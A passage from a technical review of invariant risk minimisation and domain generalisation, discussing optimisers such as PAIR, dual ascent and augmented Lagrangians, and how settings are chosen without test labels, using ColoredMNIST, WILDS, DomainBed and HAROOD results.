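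Minimising loss + λ × penalty with a fixed λ can miss some Pareto-optimal models. It is like pushing a ruler against the Pareto front from below, at an angle set by λ. The ruler can touch any point where the front bulges towards it, but it can't reach points inside a dent because it rests on the two sides. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 1, B has 0.35 and 0.5, and C has 0.40 and 0. B is Pareto optimal, but no fixed λ selects it, because it beats A only if λ is above 0.3 and beats C only if λ is below 0.1.

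It is less clear that dents in the front matter for invariance penalties. If the desired model has zero penalty and the lowest loss of all zero-penalty models, it sits at the end of the front. A large enough λ then gets arbitrarily close to it, provided that training finds the true minimum. The shape-only predictor in the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST is such a model. Dents become a problem when the desired model has a small positive penalty, for example because of sampling error. Chen and colleagues argue that adding more penalties makes dents more likely, which is plausible but hard to check for a deep network.

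Worse, the desired model may not be on the Pareto front. If IRMv1 admits a wrong solution with zero penalty and a lower loss than the shape-only predictor, that predictor is off the front, and no optimiser can make it the preferred answer. IRMX restores it to the front by adding the V-REx penalty as a third objective.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the objectives conflict during training. For each of seven penalties, they computed the cosine between the gradients of the ordinary loss and the penalty, averaged over the 50 epochs after ERM pretraining. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and a negative cosine means a small gradient descent step on one objective raises the other. They found low cosines for all seven penalties at a range of penalty weights.

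Some of this conflict is unavoidable. At any minimum of loss + λ × penalty, the gradients of the loss and the weighted penalty cancel, so their cosine is exactly −1 unless both are zero. In the two-bit model, the cosine is already −0.98 at a = 0.40 and b = 0.50, a point on the curved route from the ERM solution to the shape-only one. A low cosine may therefore mean only that the model is close to the front.

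Conflict between the loss and the penalty does more harm near the zero predictor. In the model with one feature, the loss pushes the weight c up and the penalty pushes it down everywhere between 0 and 0.25, even though both are lower at c = 0.5. An optimiser that accepted only steps that lower both would also get stuck in that interval, so there is still reason to start a multi-objective method with ERM.

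### PAIR

Chen and colleagues' method, PAIR, first trains with ERM, then passes the loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty to an existing multi-objective solver, along with a number for each called its *preference*. The solver searches for a model on the front where preference × value is the same for all three. At each step it finds which product is furthest above the rest, then sets non-negative weights for the three gradients. The combined step should bring the products closer together without raising the largest. The weight on each penalty therefore changes throughout training.

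The default preferences are 1 for the loss, 10¹⁰ for IRMv1 and 10¹² for V-REx. Taken literally, they set a target V-REx penalty of one trillionth of the loss. Sampling error makes this target unreachable on ColoredMNIST. In the two-bit model with 25,000 images per environment, a shape-only predictor typically has a V-REx penalty of about 0.000004, roughly ten million times the target. In practice, the preferences make the solver push both penalties as low as it can, giving priority to V-REx.

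With settings chosen on data from the test distribution, IRMv1 reached 67.3% accuracy on ColoredMNIST, IRMX with a fixed λ 65.8% and PAIR 69.2%. The oracle reached 72.2%. V-REx alone reached 68.6%, so PAIR beat the better of its two penalties by about half a point, less than the standard deviation between runs.

Chen and colleagues also paired IRMv1 with other penalties, using the original ColoredMNIST and the reversed version, in which shape predicts the label better than colour. By itself, IRMv1 scored 67.3% on the original and 76.9% on the reversed version. In the table, "fixed" means that both penalties share one λ:

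| Penalty added to IRMv1 | Original: alone | Original: fixed | Original: PAIR | Reversed: alone | Reversed: fixed | Reversed: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 68.6% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 83.5% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| IGA | 58.7% | 51.2% | 66.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 81.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 62.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| CLOvE | 55.6% | 66.4% | 65.0% | 74.2% | 77.7% | 75.7% |

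On the original data, PAIR mostly offsets the harm from combining penalties. Three of the four combinations do worse than IRMv1 alone. On the reversed version, where IRMv1 has a wrong solution, combining it with IGA or spectral decoupling under PAIR scores 5 to 6 points higher than either penalty alone. This is roughly what we would expect if a second penalty helps by ruling out solutions that satisfy the first.

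Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment that starts from a network trained without colour, but replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, because Adam takes large steps even when gradients are tiny. IRMv1, IRMX and IGA still drifted away from the right solution on one version of ColoredMNIST, while V-REx and PAIR kept it. V-REx had drifted in the original experiment with Adam, so the optimiser was probably part of the cause of that drift. Plain gradient descent may also have moved the network too slowly for the drift to show.

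#### PAIR on real data

The WILDS results below use the same scores as before. The one new dataset, PovertyMap, asks for the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and its score is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. The ranks compare nine methods, four of which the table leaves out:

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IRMX | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
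| CivilComments | 56.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| iWildCam | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Average rank | 4.50 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 2.17 |

PAIR has the best average rank, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. Its only large gain over ERM is on CivilComments, and it does worse than ERM on iWildCam and RxRx1. On Camelyon17 it leads ERM by 3.7 points, but its standard deviation over ten runs is 7.0, so the lead is only slightly larger than its own standard error.

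The table also understates how well IRMv1 can perform. Chen and colleagues took most baseline scores from earlier papers. In the later FeAT experiments, IRMv1 after ERM pretraining scored 30.1 on RxRx1, 28.8 on iWildCam and 75.7 on Camelyon17, all slightly above PAIR. PAIR still beats those IRMv1 runs by about 6 points on CivilComments and 2 on FMoW. The two sets of runs are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent gain over IRMv1 comes from pretraining, which doesn't require a new solver.

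#### Whether preferences remove the tuning

PAIR needed less tuning than IRMv1 on ColoredMNIST. It used the default preferences and a choice of two learning rates, while IRMv1 had a choice of five penalty weights, and PAIR's accuracy held up over a range of preferences. On FMoW, Chen and colleagues tried nine combinations of fixed weights for IRMX, which scored from 13.1 to 34.4, compared with 35.5 for PAIR. On CivilComments, the IRMX scores ranged from 70.1 to 74.3, compared with 75.2 for PAIR. The best fixed weights were only about a point behind on each dataset, so PAIR mainly protects against choosing weights badly.

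Some of the tuning has moved to other settings, though. On WILDS, Chen and colleagues tuned the preference for IRMv1 on each dataset, in steps of a factor of 100. They kept the default of 10¹⁰ only for iWildCam, and used 10⁸ for three datasets and 10¹² for two. The solver also requires non-negative objectives, but the unbiased estimate of the IRMv1 penalty from a small batch can be negative. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply negative estimates by a negative constant, whose size they also search for, between 1 and 0.0001. The length of pretraining must still be chosen too. Searching in factors of 100 is easier than searching for an exact λ, but it still requires a way to tell which result is best.

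### Letting λ rise until the constraint holds

Another way to avoid choosing λ is to say how much violation is acceptable and let training find the weight. The problem becomes: minimise the loss subject to penalty ≤ γ, where γ is a small *margin*. *Dual ascent* alternates between an ordinary step on the network, with λ held fixed, and this step on λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(penalty − γ)).

Here η is the dual step size. The multiplier λ grows while the penalty exceeds the margin and shrinks, possibly to zero, once the constraint holds.

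Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, use dual ascent with a different constraint from IRM's. They first train a generator to redraw an image as it might look in another environment, for example turning a red 5 green. The penalty is the distance between the network's predictions for the original and redrawn images. On ColoredMNIST, they compared dual ascent with training that used the same penalty but kept λ fixed. In the environment where colour usually misleads, accuracy was 27.2% with a fixed λ and 63.5% with dual ascent. The fixed λ never brought the penalty down to the margin of 0.025, whereas dual ascent kept raising λ until the penalty reached that margin.

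When either of the other two environments was the test set, the constraint held early and λ decayed to zero. The fixed weight did almost as well as dual ascent in one of these cases (73.3% compared with 73.7%) and better in the other (73.7% compared with 68.4%). A single λ evidently did not suit all three cases. A larger fixed weight might have closed much of the 36-point gap, since dual ascent ends with a λ that one could in principle have chosen from the start.

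Dual ascent could also help with the first half of the dilemma, because it in effect begins with a period of ERM pretraining. At the zero predictor the penalty is below any margin, so λ falls and the loss can move the network away. In the one-feature model, starting at c = 0.05 with λ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01, the loss moves c to 0.25 in about 59 steps. The IRMv1 penalty never exceeds 0.0039 on the way, so λ can grow by at most 0.23 times the dual step size. A barrier requires λ above 16, so the trap would return only with a dual step size of about 70 or more.

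The margin still has to be small enough to reject the ERM solution and large enough to allow for sampling error. In the two-bit ColoredMNIST model, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.0036 at the ERM solution. With 25,000 images per environment, sampling error alone gives the shape-only predictor a penalty of around 0.000015. The margin has to fall between these values, and the gap between them narrows with a smaller dataset.

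Dual ascent cannot correct a constraint that the wrong model satisfies. If a predictor that uses the shortcut has zero penalty, λ shrinks as soon as training reaches it. λ also shrinks when a network memorises its training labels, because the penalty falls far enough to count as satisfying the constraint. In both cases, a better solver for the IRMv1 constraint would find the wrong model more reliably.

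Changing the constraint may therefore matter more than changing the solver. On Camelyon17, the method of Robey and colleagues reached 94.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 73.3% for ERM. No other method covered so far comes close without labelled images from the test hospital. The generator varies the colour and brightness of the tissue images, and Robey and colleagues also got strong results when they replaced it with standard image augmentations. On FMoW, where differences between regions are harder to imitate by redrawing an image, the gain was one point. Their theory assumes that environments change only how an image looks, not how its content relates to the label. They acknowledge that ColoredMNIST breaks this assumption. The method works there because the generator happens to vary the colour, which is the shortcut, without changing the digit. If it also changed the digit's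 shape, the constraint would suppress the invariant feature.

#### The augmented Lagrangian

Even a heavy penalty leaves a little of the shortcut behind, and making it heavier narrows the ravine that gradient descent has to follow. The *augmented Lagrangian* method gets around this by adding a second term. Lavado, Soares and Micheletti (2023), in *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks*, write the objective for a loss F and a constraint C = 0 as

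F + λ·C + (ρ/2)·C²,

where ρ is now a penalty coefficient, not the shape correlation of the two-bit model. After each round of training, λ ← λ + ρ·C. The linear term gradually takes over the work of holding the constraint, so ρ can stay moderate. If ρ is too large, each round is slow and badly conditioned. If it is too small, the solution strays from the constraint.

In the two-bit model, for example, the loss near the shape-only predictor is 0.375 − 0.525b + ½b², where b is the reliance on colour. Suppose we could impose b = 0 directly, with ρ = 10. The first round leaves b = 0.048, as an ordinary penalty with the same coefficient would. The update then sets λ to 0.48, and the next two rounds reduce b to 0.004 and then 0.0004. An ordinary penalty would need a coefficient of about 1,300 to reduce b to 0.0004.

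For IRM, C would have to be the signed IRMv1 derivative g_e in each environment rather than the squared penalty. The squared penalty has zero gradient at the right solution, but relying more on colour would still lower the loss there, so no finite λ could hold the model exactly at that solution.

Lavado and colleagues tested a version for small batches, which updates λ only if the violation has dropped enough and otherwise raises ρ by a fixed factor, up to a limit. It gave better accuracy and smaller violations than fixed penalties on standard image datasets. However, the constraints were ordinary ones on the network's weights, such as keeping them non-negative, and the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. For IRM, the evidence is the earlier comparison in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, where an augmented Lagrangian solver escaped the zero predictor,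 but its final test loss was still nearly three times its training loss.

### Batch size

Computing every step on the full training set causes part of the poor accuracy on ColoredMNIST. When Zhang, Sharma and colleagues switched seven methods to small batches, average accuracy rose from 67.02% to 68.44%. Three techniques meant to improve large-batch training, including one that looks for flat minima, reached only 67.25% to 67.63%.

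The smaller batches also shrank the gap between the best and worst methods from 2.5 points to 1.1. Some published rankings may therefore depend as much on the batch size as on the penalties.

The improvement is clearer in how evenly the models perform across test environments. The gap between the best and worst environments fell from 3.4 points to 2.0 for IRMv1, and from 8.8 to 1.7 for IRM-Game, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their predictions. Smaller batches also usually mean more steps per epoch, so the extra noise in each step may not fully explain the improvement.

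Batches can also be too small. IRMv1 squares an average, and estimating that average from a batch increases the expected square by the variance of the estimate. In the one-feature model, this adds roughly 0.75c²/n to the penalty in each environment, where n is the number of images from that environment in the batch. The extra term is smallest at c = 0, so it pulls the model towards the zero predictor. With n = 512 and λ = 100,000, it adds about 37 to the objective at c = 0.5, which moves the minimum from c = 0.5 to about c = 0.00001. Anyone who reduces the batch size therefore has to retune λ or remove this extra term.

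Computing the derivative on two independent batches and multiplying the results removes the bias that comes from squaring a noisy derivative. This product can be negative, and PAIR has to adjust it. The noise is probably more of a problem on Camelyon17, where a batch of 32 images contains about ten from each training hospital. Koyama and Yamaguchi's trouble with small batches under IGA is consistent with this, since IGA's penalty is also a square of noisy averages.

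### BLOC-IRM, a two-level alternative

IRMv1 avoids training a separate classifier for each environment by testing only whether the outputs need rescaling. BLOC-IRM, by Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, does train these classifiers, but takes only one gradient step on each before updating the features. It averages the classifiers into one, then updates the features to lower the averaged classifier's loss, backpropagating through the inner gradient step.

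Averaging alone does not make a classifier invariant. If the features contain only colour, the best weights in the two ColoredMNIST environments are 0.6 and 0.8, and their average, 0.7, is optimal in neither. BLOC-IRM therefore penalises the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the averaged classifier. For colour, the gradients are +0.1 and −0.1, so it incurs a penalty. For shape, the best weight is 0.5 in both environments, so the gradients are zero. The gradient covers every weight of the classifier, which makes the test stricter than IRMv1's as long as the features keep shape and colour separate. BLOC-IRM still requires choosing a penalty weight.

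BLOC-IRM had the highest average accuracy on all five datasets in the main comparison, but by small margins on photographs. It beat ERM by 1.0 point on CelebA, 0.4 on PACS and 0.4 on VLCS, another collection of photographs from several sources. On PACS, ERM's standard deviation between runs was about as large as the gain, and BLOC-IRM's was about half the gain. On the artificial CifarMnist dataset, BLOC-IRM scored 63.7% and ERM 40.4%, but the simpler IRMv1 penalty achieved most of that improvement, scoring 61.5%.

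### Reweighting classifiers instead of enforcing one rule

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives up the idea that one classifier should suit every environment. It allows the relation between an image's content and its label to differ between environments, as it might between camera traps in a forest and on a plain. Its method, LADDER, learns *content* features for predicting the label and *style* features for recognising the environment. It then freezes both and fits a separate classifier on the content features for each training environment.

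For a new environment, LADDER needs a set of unlabelled images. It compares the distribution of their style features with that of each training environment and picks the K nearest environments. The classifier from environment e gets a weight proportional to exp(−d_e/τ), where d_e is the distance to e and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest environments. The prediction is the weighted average of the classifiers' outputs. No network parameters change at this stage. Jiang and colleagues report gains in accuracy on simulated data, FMoW and a version of iWildCam.

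LADDER's training objective still has four penalty weights, including one on a term that removes information about the environment from the content features, in addition to the hyperparameters K and τ. LADDER also needs many environments. One term in its error bound is (K/E)^(1/d), where E is the number of training environments and d is the number of dimensions in which style varies. With K = 1 and d = 4, the term is 0.76 for the three training hospitals of Camelyon17 and 0.25 for the 243 training locations of iWildCam.

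The guarantee assumes that environments with similar styles have similar rules. On ColoredMNIST, red and green are equally common in all three environments, so style doesn't indicate which way colour relates to the label. If the classifiers can use colour, those from the two training environments both rely on it in the same direction, and no weighted average of them would reverse that at test time.

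## Rules for choosing a model when the test environment is unseen

Every remedy described so far requires choosing a setting, such as a penalty weight, a pretraining length, a margin or a preference. Training several models with different settings and picking one is called *model selection*. In ordinary machine learning, the usual rule is to pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the test data, but no such data exist when the test environment is unseen.

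Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Like any learning problem, it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. The four common rules make different assumptions:

| Rule | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | Set aside part of each training environment, pool these parts, and pick the model with the highest accuracy on them | The test environment resembles the training environments |
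| Leave one environment out | For each setting, train once without each environment in turn and average the accuracies on the missing ones; retrain on all of them with the best setting | All the environments, including the test one, are random draws from one larger population |
| Further environment | Keep one environment out of training altogether and pick the model with the highest accuracy there | The test environment differs from the training data in much the same way as the further environment does |
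| Oracle | Pick the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test environment | None, but these data are unavailable in practice |

The WILDS benchmarks provide a separate environment for validation, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. In FMoW, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from after 2015, so the validation set reflects part of the same change over time. Reserving an environment for validation leaves one fewer for training, and a penalty can rule out more shortcuts when it compares more environments. Leaving out one environment at a time lets the final model train on all of them, but each trial model still trains on one fewer, and the number of training runs multiplies.

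Another suggestion is to tune the settings on a different dataset that has labels for all its environments, then reuse them. This works only if the two datasets are closely related. The right penalty weight depends on the weight decay, the sample size and the strength of each feature, and two datasets are unlikely to match on all of these.

### What each rule selects on ColoredMNIST

On held-out data from the two ColoredMNIST training environments, a colour-only model scores about 85% and a shape-only model 75%. No model that combines the two features beats 85%, because the best guess is always the label that colour indicates, whatever the shape. The first rule must therefore select the colour-only model, however good the other candidates are. More held-out data would not help, because 85% is already a correct estimate of accuracy in the training environments, and the test environment is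 different.

Leaving out one environment at a time also fails. A colour-only model scores 90% or 80% on the held-out environment, which again averages 85%. Each trial also trains on only one environment, while an invariance penalty needs at least two.

Validation in a further environment would select the shape-only model over the colour-only one if colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time there. Random colours would be enough, even without reversing the shortcut, because the colour-only model would then score 50%.

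Chen and colleagues tested the first rule as part of their work on PAIR. They trained a small convolutional network on two of the three ColoredMNIST environments and tested it on the third, taking each as the test environment in turn. Every method got 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole search three times. The columns show how often colour agrees with the label in the test environment:

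| Method | 90%, chosen on training data | 80%, chosen on training data | 10%, chosen on training data | 10%, chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 73.4% | 10.0% | 28.8% |
| GroupDRO | 72.6% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 38.1% |
| IRMv1 | 72.3% | 72.6% | 9.9% | 59.4% |
| Fishr | 72.2% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 56.7% |

In the first two columns, the reversed environment is one of the two training environments. Colour agrees with the label in only about half the training examples, so even ERM learns shape. In the third column, all four methods score the same as a colour-only classifier would. The last column shows that the search for IRMv1 did produce much better models, but they could not be identified from held-out training data.

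The rule can even favour runs in which the penalty has almost no effect. Fishr was trained for 5,000 steps, with the penalty off during a warm-up period. The search drew the length of this warm-up from between 0 and 5,000 steps. A run with a warm-up near the maximum is almost pure ERM, and on ColoredMNIST it should score well on held-out training data.

### Scores tuned on the test environment

The best-known successes of penalised methods on ColoredMNIST, including 66.9% for IRMv1, 68.7% for V-REx and 69.2% for PAIR, came from settings tuned on the test environment. Zhang and colleagues, who did the same in the Bonsai experiments, call this "peeking" and consider it hard to avoid on such a small dataset. These scores show that a method can produce a good model, but not that a user without test labels could identify it.

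Baselines also change with the way experimenters tune them. ERM has no penalty weight, yet its accuracy in the reversed-colour environment varies by almost 19 points:

| Network | How the experimenters chose the model | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (PAIR paper) | Held-out training data | 10.0% |
| Convolutional (PAIR paper) | Test environment | 28.8% |
| Fully connected (PAIR paper) | Test environment, always after the last of 500 epochs | 17.1% |
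| Fully connected (Bonsai paper) | Test environment, including the stopping time | 27.3% |

The two fully connected networks also differ in depth, width and learning rate, so tuning alone does not explain the gap between 17.1% and 27.3%. The first two rows give a cleaner comparison because they use the same type of network and search space. Changing the selection rule there raised ERM by 18.8 points. A new method therefore needs a baseline tuned by the same rule, or its apparent gain may come from the rule.

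### DomainBed

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a testbed that applies the same rules to every method. The first version covered nine methods, including ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL, on seven image datasets. Each environment served in turn as the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

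They also restricted the oracle to comparing the 20 models at the end of training, so it could not be used to choose a stopping time. They used 20% of the test environment's images to choose the model and the other 80% to compute the reported score. Even with these limits, they do not regard the oracle as a valid way to benchmark a method.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2 points on the four datasets where the paper compared them. The paper attributes this to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning, and on one dataset to more training data. Earlier methods might also have improved with these changes, but when all nine were given them, none beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule.

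The averages hide a large difference between ColoredMNIST and the other datasets. These are the accuracies for ERM and IRM, with the last two columns calculated from the published scores:

| Selection rule | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM | ColoredMNIST: ERM | ColoredMNIST: IRM | Other six: ERM | Other six: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
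| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

With the oracle, IRM has a slightly higher overall average than ERM, but only because of ColoredMNIST, where it leads by almost 12 points. On the other six datasets, it is nearly 2 points behind on average. Test labels help IRM a great deal when the shortcut reverses, but otherwise they help it less than they help ERM.

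Selecting models by leaving out one environment did worst, and again most of the shortfall comes from ColoredMNIST. This is probably because each trial there trains on only one environment. If colour and label agree 80% of the time in that environment and 10% in the held-out one, every model that learned to rely on colour scores badly on the held-out one. The rule then favours settings under which the network learns very little, and these still work poorly when it is retrained on both environments.

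DomainBed is now six years old, and its first version did not include V-REx, Fishr or any of the remedies in the previous sections. The budget of 20 trials also puts methods with more settings at a disadvantage, because it covers less of their search space. But this disadvantage is realistic, because users with limited computing power have the same problem.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a selection rule is incomplete and that whoever proposes the method should supply the rule. They also asked researchers to label oracle results as such and to state how they limited access to the test data. By this standard, most of the penalties in the earlier sections were incomplete when first published.

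### A benchmark from 2026

More recently, in *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 16 methods for recognising people's activities and other states from wearable sensors that record motion and body signals. They used six datasets to test models on new people, new sensor positions on the body, later times and data from other studies. They trained 88,320 convolutional networks and transformers, and chose settings with either held-out training data or an oracle.

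No method was best everywhere, and ERM was the most accurate when the sensor moved to a new position. The oracle added nearly 2 points, about the same as in DomainBed, even though this oracle had the extra advantage of choosing and scoring models on the same test data. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same under both rules, although plain ERM moved from 11th to 8th among the convolutional networks. Unlike ColoredMNIST, these datasets were not designed to have a strong cue that reverses at test, which probably explains why the rule mattered much less.

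Other choices mattered more. ERM++, an improved recipe for ordinary training, ranked first with convolutional networks but 14th with transformers. On recordings of muscle activity, Lu and colleagues also varied how many consecutive readings the model received at once:

| Readings per example | ERM | V-REx | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.4% | 62.7% | 77.4% |
| 200 | 72.8% | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| 500 | 75.6% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

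V-REx is almost 13 points behind ERM with short examples but slightly ahead with long ones, so whether the penalty looks harmful depends on which length is tested. Fishr beats ERM at all three lengths. Lu and colleagues recommend Fishr, CORAL and Fish to users who don't know which method to choose.

### Selecting by loss and penalty together

If accuracy in the training environments cannot reveal a shortcut, the penalty might. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a selection rule, PAIR-s, to accompany the PAIR optimiser. Each model gets a score based on a weighted sum of its loss and its penalty. The aim is to find a model that keeps both small, with priority to the penalty. On ColoredMNIST, the rule works as follows for IRMv1 and Fishr:

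1. Within each training run, look only at the last five points where the program recorded the losses, and keep the one with the best score.
2. Across the 20 runs, discard those whose accuracy on held-out training data is below the midpoint between the lowest and the highest.
3. Pick the run with the best score among those that remain.

The first two steps are necessary because a network that has learned nothing has almost no penalty. But the cutoff in the second step depends on the worst run in the search. Suppose the best run follows colour and scores 85%. If the worst run scores 50%, the cutoff is 67.5%, and a shape-only model that scores 75% passes. If the worst run scores 70%, the cutoff is 77.5%, and the rule discards the shape-only model before comparing any penalties.

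| Method and rule | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, held-out accuracy | 72.3% | 72.6% | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| IRMv1, PAIR-s | 67.4% | 64.8% | 24.2% | 52.2% |
| Fishr, held-out accuracy | 72.2% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 51.8% |
| Fishr, PAIR-s | 69.1% | 70.9% | 22.6% | 54.2% |

PAIR-s raises IRMv1's accuracy by 14.3 points in the reversed-colour environment but lowers it by 4.9 and 7.8 points in the other two, so the average hardly changes. Accuracy in the reversed-colour environment is now 24.2%, still well below guessing and far below the 59.4% achieved by selecting on test data. On PACS, IRMv1's average accuracy rises from 83.5% to 85.1%, mostly because accuracy on sketches rises by 7 points. On TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, the average falls from 44.9% to 41.1%, although accuracy at the worst location improves slightly.

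Noise is one reason the gain is limited. Chen and colleagues calculated the scores from single small batches of training data, which they acknowledge can seriously distort the comparison between models. In the two-bit model, estimating the IRMv1 derivative from 64 images in each of the two original training environments and squaring it gives the shape-only predictor an average penalty of about 0.006 by chance alone, more than the ERM solution's true penalty of 0.0036. Computing the penalty on all the training data would remove most of this noise with little extra computation.

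More data would not help when a wrong solution or memorisation makes the penalty misleading, because PAIR-s can then select the wrong model for the same reason that training did. PAIR-s also cannot choose between ERM models, which have no penalty to score.

### Nineteen test environments instead of one

Even with an agreed selection rule, a single test environment can give a misleading ranking of methods. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues trained models on the usual ColoredMNIST environments and tested each one at 19 rates of disagreement between colour and label, from 5% to 95%. At the standard test rate of 90%, IRM-Game was the most accurate of three methods, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. At rates below 40%, the order was reversed.

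A short calculation shows what this reversal means. Let β be the disagreement rate, A a model's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and B its accuracy on the rest. Changing β changes only the mix of these two kinds of image, so

accuracy at β = (1 − β)·A + β·B.

This is a straight line. Over the 19 environments, the average is (A + B)/2 and the gap between the best and the worst is 0.9 times the difference between A and B. The published figures, for training on the full dataset at every step, are:

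| Method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on grey images | 73.4% | 0.3 points |
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 points |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 4.4 points |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 8.8 points |
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 points |

The gap shows that ERM is nearly always right in some environments and nearly always wrong in others, which is why its average is close to chance. For IRM-Game, the formula gives an accuracy of roughly 61% where colour agrees with the label and 70% where it disagrees. IRM-Game has therefore overcorrected. Instead of ignoring colour, it slightly favours the label opposite to the one colour suggests, which helps only where colour usually misleads.

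The order of the other two methods is less certain. In their three-way comparison, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues report averages of 67.13% for IRMv1 and 67.05% for Fishr, but in their main results Fishr is ahead, with 67.49%. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller.

Overcorrection also affects tuning. Choosing settings by accuracy at β = 0.9 favours models that reverse the link between colour and label seen in training. A classifier that used only this reversed link would score 90% there, above the 75% possible from shape, but only 5% at β = 0.05. On ColoredMNIST, two test environments with very different values of β are enough to reveal such a model, because accuracy changes linearly with β and two points determine the line. Accuracy on photographs from different hospitals or countries follows no such formula, so results from two of them are a much weaker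 guide to a third.

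## How well validation scores predict accuracy in a new environment

Every selection rule works only if models with better validation scores are also more accurate in the new environment. Researchers check this by training many models and plotting each one's accuracy outside the training distribution against its accuracy inside it. For many pairs of datasets the points lie close to a rising straight line, a pattern that Miller and colleagues named "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Recht and colleagues had already seen it in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs. Where the pattern holds, choosing by ordinary validation accuracy works well, because the model that scores best in validation is still the best in the new environment, even though every model may lose accuracy there.

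The pattern has exceptions. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which the two accuracies are unrelated or move in opposite directions, including Miller and colleagues' own paper. Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that the relation is sometimes negative on real datasets, and Sanyal and colleagues examined in 2024 how noisy data can disrupt this relation. Kay and colleagues conclude that, in general, validation data from a different distribution cannot be used to choose a model reliably.

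ColoredMNIST shows how the direction can change. Take a pool of classifiers that follow shape on some share of the images, picked at random, and colour on the rest. Their accuracies are:

| Environment | Always colour | Half and half | Always shape | Change in test accuracy per point gained in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (colour agrees 85% on average) | 85% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Test, colour agrees 80% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% | +0.5 points |
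| Test, colour agrees 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Test, colour agrees 10% | 10% | 42.5% | 75% | −6.5 points |

Validation scores and test accuracy are perfectly linearly related in all three test environments, but the slope depends on how well the shortcut, colour, still predicts the test labels. The slope is positive when colour predicts them better than shape does, and in that case a method that removes colour can only lose accuracy.

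Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks with a strong positive relation between training and test accuracy may not test robustness to shortcuts. If the models with the highest training accuracy also do best at test, a model doesn't score better by giving up a feature that helps in training. This would help to explain why ERM is so hard to beat on most DomainBed datasets.

A positive relation also depends on which models are in the pool, so it is not conclusive. Suppose every classifier follows colour on half the images, and they differ only in how accurately they recognise digits. Better digit recognition then raises training and test accuracy by the same amount, even if colour agrees with the label in only 10% of test images. The plot would rise, although a classifier that ignored colour would be far better than any of them. To tell whether a benchmark tests for a shortcut,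 one needs some models that avoid it.

### Seed noise on Camelyon17

Zhang and colleagues plotted test accuracy on Camelyon17, a tumour dataset from five hospitals, against the penalty weight λ for IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE. As λ changed, accuracy rose and fell erratically after ERM pretraining but varied much more smoothly on frozen Bonsai features. They also plotted test accuracy against validation accuracy, measured separately on held-out images from the training hospitals and on images from the fourth hospital. With Bonsai, both validation scores varied less and predicted test accuracy much better.

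Noise between random seeds could by itself produce the erratic curves. After ERM pretraining, the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 13 points for the three penalties, compared with 2 to 3 points on frozen two-round Bonsai features. If all eight values of λ in the search were equally good and single runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, averages over five independent runs would still have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The highest of the eight averages would then be about 6 points too high by chance. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points between single runs, this error would be about 1.6 points.

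Freezing the features reduces the noise only if they are good, since results on frozen ERM features still varied by about 10 points. Selection is also easier on Bonsai features because the penalties barely improve on ERM there, so a bad choice of λ lowers accuracy only slightly.

Noise is only one reason for a validation score to mislead. The other is that the best model in the validation data may really not be the best one at test. A simple formula separates the two. Let r be the correlation between the settings' true accuracies in the two environments, s the standard deviation of those true accuracies, and n the standard deviation of independent noise in each measured score. The correlation between the measured scores is then

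r·s² / (s² + n²).

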